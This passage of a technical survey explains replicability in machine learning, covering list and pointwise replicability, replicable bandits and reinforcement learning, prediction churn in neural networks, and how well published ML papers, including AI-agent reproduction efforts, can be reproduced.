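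A class has a finite list number exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, so dropping the seed does not change which classes are learnable. The two numbers can still differ widely. For example, the thresholds on $2^d$ points have Littlestone dimension $d$ but list number 2. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) extends the list number to agnostic learning. Hopkins and Moran explain that in this setting, finite Littlestone dimension guarantees a finite list at each fixed error, but does not guarantee a single list size that works for every permitted error.

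With a list of ten possible outputs, two teams may get the same output only about one time in ten. A second team can still check its output against a published list, but the first team has to run its learner many times to find the outputs on it.

### How long the list must be

Even estimating the bias of a single coin requires a list of two estimates. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a chain of similar coins. Suppose an algorithm tosses a coin 1,000 times and, for each possible bias, has one canonical estimate that is within 0.05 of the bias and that it returns with probability at least 2/3. The chain consists of coins with biases 0.4, 0.4001, 0.4002 and so on up to 0.6. Moving to the next coin changes the probability of any event in 1,000 tosses by at most 0.1. The first coin's canonical estimate therefore still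 appears more than half of the time on the second coin, so it must be the second coin's canonical estimate too. After 2,000 such steps, the coins at 0.4 and 0.6 share an estimate, but no number is within 0.05 of both. The same argument works for more tosses if the steps are smaller.

An algorithm can easily achieve a list of two by estimating the bias to within ε/2 and rounding to the nearest multiple of ε. Because this grid is fixed, the algorithm returns each of two answers about equally often when the bias is near a rounding boundary. This violates ρ-replicability but is allowed here because the list can contain both answers.

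With two coins, an algorithm can round each pair of estimates to a grid of squares. Four squares meet at every corner, so the list may need four entries, and with d coins it may need $2^d$. If every second row is shifted by half a square, like bricks in a wall, at most three squares meet at any point. Dixon and colleagues use a similar arrangement of cubes in d dimensions, in which at most d + 1 cubes come close to any point.

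Every algorithm needs at least d + 1 entries. The proof colours every possible vector of biases by the algorithm's most likely output. No colour can touch two opposite faces of the cube of bias vectors, because one estimate cannot be accurate at both. A version of Sperner's lemma, a result from topology, then implies that some point has at least d + 1 colours arbitrarily close to it.

Suppose a list of two were enough for two coins, with failure probability 1/4. Then the most likely output for any bias vector has probability at least 3/8. Three bias vectors close to the special point have three different most likely outputs. If the vectors are close enough, each of these outputs has probability above 1/3 at the special point. These three probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

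The shortest list also has a price in data. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, show that, up to logarithmic factors, a list of d + 1 takes

$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

tosses in total, counting all coins. Ordinary estimation takes d/ε², and the earlier method with cubes took d³/ε². For 100 coins and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 4 million, 40,000 and 400 million tosses.

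The new algorithm uses the plain grid again but moves the estimates diagonally. It draws one random number between 0 and ε, adds it to all d estimates, and rounds each down to a multiple of ε. As the added number grows from 0 to ε, each coordinate crosses one grid line, so the point passes through at most d + 1 cells. The teams can draw their numbers separately because every draw leads to one of the same d + 1 outputs. The algorithm keeps tossing the coins until it can identify the point's cell with high confidence, and it gives up in the rare cases where a coordinate is extremely close to a grid line.

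The matching lower bound uses a stronger form of the colouring lemma: for any distance r up to 2ε, some point has at least $(1+r/6\varepsilon)^d$ colours within distance r of it. An algorithm with too few tosses cannot distinguish these neighbouring bias vectors, so at that point it would have to return each of their outputs with noticeable probability, and the probabilities would again add up to more than 1. With a list of k entries, for k between d + 1 and $2^d$, the total number of tosses is about d²/(ε² log k), so a list of polynomial length reduces the total by at most a logarithmic factor.

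Dixon and colleagues also define certificate replicability, which brings back a shared random string r and counts its bits. For d coins with bias vector b, an algorithm is ℓ-certificate replicable if

$$\Pr_{r\in\{0,1\}^{\ell}}\Big[\text{some } v_r \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } b \text{ has } \Pr[A\text{ outputs }v_r]\ge 1-\delta\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

This is the two-parameter form of ρ-replicability with η = ν = δ and an added accuracy requirement. The algorithm may use private randomness besides r. For d coins, an r of $\lceil\log_2(d/\delta)\rceil$ bits is enough, which is 14 bits for 100 coins and δ = 0.01. Since ℓ bits allow at most $2^\ell$ canonical outputs, the bound on lists implies that 100 coins need at least 7 bits. Teams that can agree on a random number between 1 and 16,384 therefore do not have to accept a list of possible outputs, although each coin then needs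 on the order of d²/(ε²δ²) tosses.

### Agreement on predictions

Many users never inspect a filter. They submit an email and want the same answer from either team. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye call a learner ρ-pointwise replicable if, for every distribution and every fixed query x,

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\big[A(S;r)(x)\ne A(S';r)(x)\big]\;\le\;\rho .$$

The two runs share the seed again, but the condition applies to one query at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 possible emails, and the filters from the two runs disagree on each with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The filters agree on any given email 99% of the time, but they differ on ten emails on average, and the probability that they are identical is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

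The learner of Hopkins and colleagues behaves much like this. It trains an ordinary learner on about 1/ρ² separate samples and has the resulting hypotheses vote on x. The shared seed supplies a random threshold for each query, and the learner labels x as spam if the share of votes for spam exceeds that threshold. If 62% of the first team's hypotheses vote for spam and 63% of the second team's do, their labels differ only if the threshold falls between those two shares, which happens with probability 0.01.

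This is why a finite VC dimension is enough. It guarantees that an ordinary learner exists, and for a fixed query the vote share is a single average, which stabilizes over many runs. The teams don't have to pick the same function out of infinitely many, a requirement that makes thresholds on the line impossible to learn replicably.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee because a single draw of the random thresholds can produce labels with much more error than the hypotheses that voted, even though the error is the same on average. Suppose there are only two possible emails, equally likely and both spam, and each of the two available hypotheses mislabels a different one. The best possible risk is then 1/2. The votes are split evenly on both emails, so with probability 1/4 the thresholds label both "not spam" and the risk is 1. An anonymous reviewer used this example to show an error in an earlier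 version of the paper. The corrected learner estimates the labels of frequent emails directly and uses the vote only for rare ones, whose errors average out.

Its sample size is about d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴), where d is the VC dimension and α the permitted excess risk. Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, proves that the second term is unnecessary when the domain is finite or countable. With β as the permitted probability of an inaccurate result, the optimal rate is

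$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left[\frac{d}{\rho^2}+\log\frac1\beta\right]\right)$$

for α, β and ρ below 1/10. For d = 10 and α = β = ρ = 0.05, this is 1.6 million examples without constants, while an ordinary learner needs about 5,200 and the term that Zhang removed would add 64 million.

Zhang's learner also starts from a vote, but it generates many candidate labellings from it and selects one with low error on fresh data. This selection depends on all queries at once, so a small change in the data about one email could alter the answer for another. To limit this, Zhang arranges the candidates along a continuous curve, which the seed determines apart from the vote shares, and selects a point on it by a rule that changes little from one sample to the next. Finally, the learner compares its result with an ordinary hypothesis and switches to that hypothesis only if its own result is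 clearly worse. Because it rarely switches, the ordinary hypothesis does not have to be replicable, and high confidence adds log(1/β) to the number of samples needed for replicability instead of multiplying that number by log(1/β).

The guarantee weakens quickly as a user makes more queries. At ρ = 0.01, it gives no assurance that two filters agree on all of 100 emails. Extending the guarantee to all 100 with the union bound requires ρ/100 per email, and so about 10,000 times as many examples.

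Approximate replicability concerns the whole distribution instead of a fixed query. A learner is (ρ, γ)-approximately replicable if

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\Big[\Pr_{x}\big[A(S;r)(x)\ne A(S';r)(x)\big]>\gamma\Big]\;<\;\rho ,$$

where x is a fresh unlabelled example. If one hypothesis in the class is perfect, accuracy almost provides this by itself, because two hypotheses with risk at most γ/2 disagree on at most a γ fraction of examples. But the definition also covers noisy labels, where two equally good hypotheses can disagree almost everywhere. For such data, Hopkins and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least about d/(α²(ρ + γ)²) examples. With γ = ρ, their learner matches this rate up to logarithmic factors once d is large enough.

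Two runs of a learner can agree on most examples and still often disagree on a particular one. For example, a learner might receive 2,000 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and place its threshold at the largest number labelled 0. Two runs almost never disagree on more than 1% of numbers. But for a query 0.00035 below the true threshold, each run gives the wrong label with probability about 1/2, so the runs disagree about half of the time. Approximate replicability would therefore be of little use to a loan applicant close to the cut-off.

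Both versions still need a shared seed, which, as noted earlier, is necessary even when two hypotheses only have to agree on half of the distribution. The proof again works by colouring a region. It takes two points whose labels each lean one way or the other, and represents the two leanings as a position in a square. The colour of each position shows which of the four labellings a deterministic learner is likely to return. Accuracy fixes the first label along the left and right edges and the second label along the top and bottom edges, so the regions of two opposite labellings must meet somewhere. Where they meet, each of these labellings has probability at least 0.1, so two runs disagree on both points at least 2% of the time.

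Semi-replicability keeps the demand for identical outputs but lets the teams share a pool U of unlabelled examples in addition to the seed:

$$\Pr_{U,S,S',r}\big[A(S;U,r)=A(S';U,r)\big]\;\ge\;1-\rho .$$

Both teams can use the pool to estimate which examples are common. They can treat hypotheses that label the pool identically as one, which leaves a finite class, and finite classes have replicable learners. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a pool of d/α examples is enough, and each team also needs d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples. For d = 10 and α = ρ = 0.05, the pool has 200 examples and each team needs 16 million labelled examples. A third team needs both the seed and the same pool, since another pool may lead to a different hypothesis.

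### Sequences of decisions

Suppose a newsletter publisher has K possible subject lines, uses one each day for T days, and counts how many readers open each day's email. Choosing the subject lines is a multi-armed bandit problem. If a program does this, its choices determine what data it gets, because each day it gets a count only for the subject line it used. Its regret is the total expected number of opens it loses by not using the best subject line every day.

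Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues (2022), in *Replicable Bandits*, require the whole sequence of choices to match. If $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the choices on day t in two runs with the same seed and independent rewards, then

$$\Pr\big[(a_1,\dots,a_T)=(a'_1,\dots,a'_T)\big]\;\ge\;1-\rho .$$

*Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) shows how this fits the original definition. All the rewards can be pictured as a table drawn in advance, with one entry for each use of each subject line. The table is the sample, and the program's sequence of choices is the output.

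Standard bandit programs choose again after every reward, so two runs have a million chances to diverge in a million days. Replicable programs reduce these chances by choosing rarely. The program in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) keeps using a subject line until that line's total number of uses has doubled. With ten subject lines and a million days, it makes at most about 200 choices, and it bases each on averages rounded to a randomly placed grid, as in rSTAT.

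Let Δ(a) be the amount by which option a falls short of the best one. Esfandiari and colleagues bound the regret by a sum of terms of order K² ln T/(ρ²Δ(a)). The 2024 paper separates the cost of learning from the cost of replicability:

$$\Big(\ln T+\big(K/\rho\big)^2\,\ln\ln T\Big)\cdot\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{1}{\Delta(a)},$$

where a* is the best option. The second term in the brackets grows more slowly with T, so replicability is free in the limit, but the limit is remote. With two options and ρ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger until T reaches about $10^{1400}$. In the worst case over all Δ, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order √T/ρ.

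Bollini and colleagues (2026) add limits on costs, such as a budget, and keep both the regret and the total violation of the limits at order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026), the program receives only which of two options somebody prefers. If d features describe each option, the program's regret is of order d³√T/ρ, again up to logarithmic factors.

In reinforcement learning, actions also change the situation in which the program finds itself. A robot on a grid, for instance, moves from square to square and collects a reward at certain goals. The result of training is a policy, which assigns an action to each state. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, ask only for the final policies π and π′ of two runs to match:

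$$\Pr\big[\pi=\pi'\big]\;\ge\;1-\rho .$$

Their printed definition states this requirement separately for each state and action, which is closer to pointwise replicability, but their theorems establish it for entire policies. They also consider stricter requirements: that the runs agree on the estimated value of every state, or on a full model of how actions lead from one state to another. A model determines the values and the values determine a policy, so replicating the policy is the easiest of the three.

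The simplest setting has a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action on request. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best from about

$$\frac{N^3\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\rho^2}$$

simulated steps. N is the number of pairs of a state and an action, δ is the permitted failure probability, and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, N is 100. Correlated sampling reduces N³ to N², which saves a factor of 100 here, but its running time is exponential in N. A relaxed version, in which the two policies only have to be close, needs fewer steps still.

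Without a simulator, the program has to explore, and two runs may see different states. The exploring algorithm of Eaton and colleagues assigns unfamiliar actions the highest possible reward, so it tries them. It treats an action as familiar once its estimated number of visits passes a random threshold from the shared seed. Two runs therefore usually mark the same actions as familiar at the same stage and match in every intermediate policy as well as the last one. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) reduces the data needed. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, its bound at a constant ρ is of order S²AH¹¹ log(1/δ)/ε², but the running time is exponential in SH.

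*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies list replicability to reinforcement learning. The strong form of the definition requires the whole course of a run, not just the final policy, to come from a short list that the environment determines. Teams using different seeds can then end up with different policies, but only a few are possible.

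## How far trained neural networks are from replicability

Ordinary neural network training is not designed to be replicable. It starts from random weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. A trained network has millions or billions of weights, and two runs on independent samples practically never produce the same ones, even with a shared seed, so ρ is close to 1 in the strict sense. Researchers therefore usually measure how often two trained networks make different predictions.

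### Data, seed and arithmetic

Two training runs with the same code and settings can differ because of the data, the seed, or the order in which the computer does the arithmetic. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. ρ-replicability tests only the effect of new data, because the two runs share a seed and arithmetic is treated as exact. Both networks therefore start with the same weights, but their first batches already contain different examples.

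The order of additions can change a sum because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into many parts and add them in parallel. Even on one machine, the order can change between runs, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) gives two causes: operations that add partial results as they arrive, and software that picks its algorithm automatically. A deterministic mode usually prevents this on a single device. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two types of GPU are not guaranteed to add in the same order.

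Training can turn such tiny differences into large ones. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical batches with deterministic arithmetic. They then measured the loss, the error that training reduces, along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise in the loss along this line means that the copies ended up in separate low-loss regions. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to cause this. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. A new sample is a far larger disturbance than one altered weight, since it changes practically all the weights at the first step.

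Engineers can eliminate the differences in arithmetic. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained so that anyone can replay any training step and get the same bits, even on another type of processor. The software adds the terms of every sum in a fixed order. It also computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, because different processors otherwise produce different random numbers from the same seed. (Replicable boosting reserves fixed blocks of random numbers for a similar reason.) Training on six machines was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. The network can be reproduced exactly from the published data, but a team with a new sample would still get a different network.

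### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose two spam filters each classify 950 of 1,000 emails correctly. If they mislabel the same 50 emails, they agree on all 1,000. If they share no errors, they disagree on the 100 emails that one of them mislabels, or 10%. With k shared errors, they disagree on 100 − 2k emails. If their errors are independent, they share 2.5 on average and disagree on 9.5% of emails. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of inputs.

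Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured this for RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 13 language tasks, using five seeds on the same training data for each task. The table gives their results for four tasks with two possible answers. The last column shows how often the trained models would disagree if they had the same average accuracy but made errors independently.

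| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Disagreement between two runs | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a text | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% | 25.4% |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% | 43.2% |
| COPA: which cause or effect is more plausible? | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% | 39.2% |

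On QNLI and BoolQ, the runs share most of their errors, probably in part because they all start from the same pretrained network. Still, two BoolQ runs with nearly equal accuracy give different answers to about one question in twenty. On COPA, the accuracy itself varies so much between runs that you can't judge the method well from a single run. Runs tended to agree more on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41.

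Training from scratch allows more differences between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same documents and settings, but different seeds for the initial weights and for shuffling documents and packing them into batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the 410-million-weight runs had sudden jumps in the loss and lower final accuracy.

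The runs agreed much less on individual multiple-choice questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where a is the observed share of matching answers and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance alone would produce 25% agreement, as with four equally popular options, this means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the result does not show how much larger models would disagree.

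Both studies measure the effect of the seed, not of new data.

### Retraining on a new sample

Companies that regularly retrain their models have long known that individual predictions change even when accuracy does not. Quentin Cormier and colleagues called this effect "prediction churn" in 2016. Much of the later work kept the dataset fixed or compared a new model with the one already in use.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, come closer to the replicability test by changing the training sample. They trained small networks to classify molecules and materials, for example by whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme. They trained each network on a bootstrap, a sample of N examples drawn with replacement from a training set of size N. Two bootstraps overlap, but they are independent samples from the distribution that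 gives each example in the training set probability 1/N. ρ-replicability must hold for every distribution, including this one. However, each retraining also used its own seed, whereas the definition fixes the seed, so the results do not isolate the effect of new data.

Across nine datasets, two retrained networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples. On the enzyme dataset BACE, they differed in accuracy by 1.8 points but disagreed on 16.1% of the labels, or about 39 of 242 molecules. Rare classes can be much less stable than common ones. On CYP2D6, where 30% of test molecules belong to the positive class, predictions changed for 25% of those molecules and for only 8% of the others.

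More training data did not reliably reduce churn at these sizes. On BACE, churn fell from 18.2% with 200 training molecules to a low of 14.9% with 800, but was 16.1% with 968. The largest dataset, AMES, has 4,658 training molecules and a churn of 15.2%. Even the best result, 8.0% churn, is far from strict replicability. Two networks trained on that dataset disagree on about 26 of 324 test molecules, whereas two runs of a replicable learner would usually agree on all of them.

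### Averaging and distillation

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which reduces churn only if the networks differ in the way that causes it. Prastalo and Jablonka tried ensembles of five networks in which all five trained on the same bootstrap sample but started from different initial weights. On most datasets, two such ensembles had about as much churn between them as two single networks, which suggests that for these small networks the training sample affects churn more than the seed does.

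Bagging, which trains each network in an ensemble on its own bootstrap sample, cut churn by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy, but took five times as much computation. On BACE, churn fell from 16.1% to about 9.6%. Two teams with separate data may see a smaller reduction. Five bootstrap samples together contain about 99% of the original training set, so the two bagged ensembles were trained on almost the same examples, whereas two single networks shared only about 40% of the training set.

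Bagging also resembles the vote in the pointwise replicable learner of Hopkins and colleagues, but it compares the average prediction with a fixed cut-off of one half instead of a shared random one. Two ensembles, however many members they have, can therefore easily disagree about a molecule whose average prediction is very close to one half.

Distillation trains one network to imitate the predictions of another. Heinrich Jiang and co-workers used it in 2022 to keep a new model close to the one already in use. A second team using this method needs the first team's model, so the two runs are not independent and their agreement does not count as a successful replication.

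Prastalo and Jablonka use a related idea within a single run. They train two networks on separate bootstrap samples, penalise them for disagreeing with each other, and average their predictions. Compared with single networks, this reduced churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. The penalty strength chosen for the small networks lowered accuracy by 26 points on an image task with a pretrained network, but a weaker penalty avoided this.

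A team that lacks the resources for these methods can still identify predictions that are likely to change by retraining once on another bootstrap sample. Reviewing the 30% of test examples on which the two networks disagreed most caught 48% to 83% of the prediction changes across ten retrainings.

### Experiments with replicable algorithms

A few experiments have tested algorithms that are proven to be replicable. In 2023 Eaton and colleagues tested one on a small grid world with two rewarded goals, where a simulated robot slips sideways 30% of the time. The routes to the two goals are nearly equally good, so an ordinary algorithm may learn to head for different goals when trained on different samples.

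The algorithm repeatedly estimates how much future reward each action leads to and rounds every estimate with rSTAT and the shared seed. Eaton and colleagues made 150 runs with different samples, aiming for ρ = 0.2. Ordinary learning at the chosen accuracy needs at most about 13,000 simulator calls per round, each returning one outcome for every action in every state. They tried multiples of this number, up to 32 times as many calls. The share of runs with identical estimates for all states rose with the number of calls and was high when the sample was large enough and the rounding coarse enough.

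The theoretical bound is far higher, multiplying the ordinary number of calls by up to N²/ρ², where N is the number of state-action pairs, and further logarithmic factors. For N = 100 and ρ = 0.2, N²/ρ² alone is 250,000. However, Eaton and colleagues compared the largest group of identical results with a threshold of 1 − ρ, or 80% of runs, which is easier to reach than ρ-replicability. If 80% of runs match and the rest all differ, two runs chosen at random agree only about 64% of the time.

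Larger problems have too many states to list. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) instead describe each state and action by d fixed features and estimate future reward as a weighted sum of them. They find the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and round each weight to a randomly shifted grid. The penalty gives the loss a single lowest point and keeps that point from moving much when the sample changes.

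They tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Each of 100 runs used a random sample of an existing dataset, and the grid cells were 0.2 wide. A fraction of the data was enough for the runs to produce identical weights that balanced the pole well. But the samples all came from one dataset, so larger samples overlapped more, which by itself makes identical weights more likely.

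The guarantees require incomparably more data. For learning from a simulator, the bound grows as

$$\frac{d^{6}k^{3}H^{23}}{\varepsilon^{8}\rho^{2}},$$

where k is the number of reference pairs of states and actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the permitted loss of reward. Even for d = k = H = 2 and ε = ρ = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁹ samples without constants and logarithms. If the program has to explore on its own, the bound grows as $d^{56}H^{62}/(\varepsilon^{44}\rho^2)$, which gives about 3 × 10⁸¹ episodes for the same values. The experiments suggest that these worst-case bounds greatly overstate what easy problems need, but they do not establish replicability for any other problem.

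The same paper also tests quantisation, or rounding to a fixed set of values, on neural networks that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. It rounds the networks' estimates of future reward, not their weights. Suppose one network values two moves at 0.51 and 0.52, and another values them at 0.52 and 0.51. They choose different moves, but after rounding to one decimal place the values tie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule makes both choose the same move. Over 15 runs with different seeds, rounding increased the share of game situations in which two networks chose the same move. On Breakout, however, rounding alone also led to low scores, so the networks often agreed on bad moves. Adding regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, restored the scores and kept the gain in agreement. These methods do not produce identical networks or give a bound on ρ.

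### Replicable optimisation

Training a network means searching for weights with a low average loss. *Replicable Machine Learning* (Arora and Zhang, 2026) studies when such a search can be ρ-replicable. Its results bound the excess risk, which is how far the expected loss lies above its lowest possible value. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the first and third show only the dependence on the number of examples n.

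| Loss | Method | Excess risk | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz loss | Exponential mechanism with correlated sampling | $1/\sqrt n$ | Exponential |
| Strongly convex | Minimise the loss on the sample, then round the weights randomly | $\sqrt d/(\rho\sqrt n)$ | Polynomial |
| Convex | Minimise the loss plus a penalty | $n^{-1/4}$ | Polynomial |

A loss is Lipschitz if it changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights. A neural network's loss can meet this condition when the weights and inputs are bounded. The exponential mechanism picks weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as their loss on the sample rises. Two samples give similar probabilities, so with correlated sampling both teams usually pick the same weights. But the running time grows with the number of candidate sets of weights, and even 100 weights with ten possible values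 each give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates.

The polynomial-time methods need a convex loss, which has no separate valleys. If the loss is also strongly convex, its slope at distance d from the minimum is at least λd for some λ > 0. Suppose the slopes of the sample loss and the true loss differ by at most s everywhere. The sample loss has zero slope at its minimum, so the true loss has slope at most s there, and the true minimum is at most s/λ away. The two teams' minima are therefore at most 2s/λ apart, and with enough data, random rounding usually makes them equal.

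This argument fails for a loss with two minima. For a single weight w, the loss (w² − 1)²/4 is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. With step size 0.1, each training step replaces w by w + 0.1(w − w³). Near zero this multiplies w by about 1.1, so runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart and are close to 1 and −1 after about 100 steps. No useful rounding can merge those results. With the convex loss w²/2, each step multiplies w by 0.9, so the two runs move closer together. *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) relies on training steps not driving two runs apart, and it leaves non-convex losses to future work because this property fails for them. Real networks are more complicated than this example, and Kwok and colleagues did not find that the distance between their copies grew exponentially.

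Even with a strongly convex loss, the sample size would be a problem. For a model with 410 million weights, ρ = 0.1 and an excess risk of 0.1, the second rate gives about 4 trillion examples, ignoring constants. The third rate does not depend explicitly on the number of weights, but halving the excess risk multiplies the sample size by 16, compared with 4 for the other two rates.

Arora and Zhang also extend their methods to neural networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. These networks are so wide that their weights hardly change during training, and their output is almost a linear function of the weights. Training is then close to a convex problem with fixed features, and a shared seed gives both teams the same features. Large networks used in practice learn their features from the data, and Eaton and colleagues name replicable feature learning as an open problem.

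## Replicable algorithms and reproducible experiments

Two laboratories can confirm each other's findings even if their trained networks never match, because a finding is usually a claim about a method rather than a particular set of weights. ρ-replicability concerns whether the outputs themselves match. Reproducible experiments and ρ-replicable algorithms also differ in what a second team keeps from the first study.

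### What stays the same and what must match

| Kind of repetition | Program | Data | Seed | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code and data | The original | The original | Usually the original | The reported numbers, exactly or nearly |
| Independent reimplementation | Rewritten from the paper | The original | Usually new | The reported result, within a tolerance |
| New data | The same method | A new sample | Any | The conclusion, allowing for uncertainty |
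| New data and method | A new method | A new sample | Any | The conclusion |
| ρ-replicability | The original algorithm | A new i.i.d. sample from the same distribution | The original | The entire output, exactly, except with probability ρ |

ρ-replicability combines new data with the original seed and demands identical output, which experimenters normally expect only when they run the same program on the same data. A study usually needs only the same conclusion, such as that one-word filters beat memorising.

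Existing schemes have no category for repeats that use new data and get the same outcome. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) rank repeats by how rigorously they test a claim, from rerunning one's own experiment (lowest) to testing the same hypothesis with a newly designed experiment (highest). They hold that when two repeats conflict, the higher-ranking one should generally take precedence. In their table of study types, the raw outcomes stay the same only if the implementation does, and they count data collection as part of the implementation.

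*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest informal counterpart, statistical replicability. A result is statistically replicable if it still holds after a change of random seed or a new split between training and test data. This is less strict than ρ-replicability about the output, since only the claimed result has to hold, but stricter about the seed, which the second team may change. McDermott and colleagues also require technical replicability, meaning the same numbers under identical conditions, and conceptual replicability, meaning that the result holds wherever its description implies it should.

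Researchers also use "reproducible" in many other senses. Raff and colleagues sort the field's work on scientific rigour into eight aspects: repeatability, reproducibility, replicability, adaptability, model selection, label and data quality, meta and incentive, and maintainability. A paper about mislabelled data or researchers' incentives can therefore count as work on reproducibility even though it doesn't repeat an experiment.

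### Neither property implies the other

A replicable learner can produce the same false finding every time. Suppose two teams export emails from mailboxes that users have already sorted, and the export software adds the word "junk" to every message in the spam folder. This is a form of leakage, because the data contain information that a filter would not have when an email arrives. Each team uses part of its export to train a replicable learner that picks one word to identify spam, then tests the result on the rest. Both get a filter that flags emails containing "junk", and both measure an error rate of zero. But arriving emails don't carry the added word, so the filter lets all of them through, and its error rate is 40% if 40% of them are spam.

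This example is consistent with the theorems. The filter has zero risk under the distribution of exported emails, and the two outputs match as expected. The finding is false because it concerns arriving emails, which follow a different distribution. A third team using the same export software would confirm the false finding again.

Conversely, a finding can be reproduced in many studies even when the learning algorithms are far from replicable. Suppose many teams compare two ways of training a network, and each team collects its own data, uses its own seeds and trains one network by each method. No two networks have the same weights, so ρ is practically 1. Suppose also that method A's measured lead in accuracy averages 2 percentage points across studies, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points that includes variation from the data, the seeds and the test examples. If the leads follow a normal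 distribution, A comes out ahead in any one study with probability 99.8%, and in all of ten studies with probability about 98%.

This stability depends on the size of the lead. If A's average lead were only 0.35 points with the same standard deviation, A would come out ahead in 69% of studies, and two studies would have different winners 43% of the time. One can treat the study as an algorithm that takes data and returns "A" or "B". Its answers are consistent when the lead is large, but it is not ρ-replicable for a small ρ, because the definition requires consistency on every distribution, including those where A and B are nearly equal.

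### How published studies fare

The best-known early estimate comes from Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff explains that he recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were related to success. The number of authors, for instance, was not significantly related to it.

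Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, consider 63.5% probably too high, because one experienced person worked on a fairly narrow range of methods. For their own study, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, they chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced six fully and five partly. Counting both, they reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone. These numbers are small, and highly cited papers may be better than most.

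The study also shows that repeated experiments rarely give identical results. Gundersen and colleagues called an outcome identical if it matched the original exactly, and consistent if it differed but supported the same conclusion. Of the 11 papers they reproduced at least in part, only four had any experiment with an identical outcome. The other seven count as successes because their conclusions held, but their results differed even though the repeats used the original datasets, or what appeared to be the same ones.

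AI agents now do much of this work, and they are very good at rerunning code that is known to run. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on 39 papers whose code had already been shown to run. The agents were given each paper's code and data, with only a readme file for instructions. The best agent completed all 39 tasks, and the next four each missed one.

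Agents do much worse on papers chosen without that condition. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, selected 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and fixed one central result for each, together with a tolerance and a computing budget. They ran four agents once on every paper, and a separate language model checked the logs and outputs instead of trusting the agents' reports. The best agent in each group reproduced:

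- 41% of papers that released code, data and trained weights,
- 27% of papers that released code and data but no weights,
- 15% of papers that released no code.

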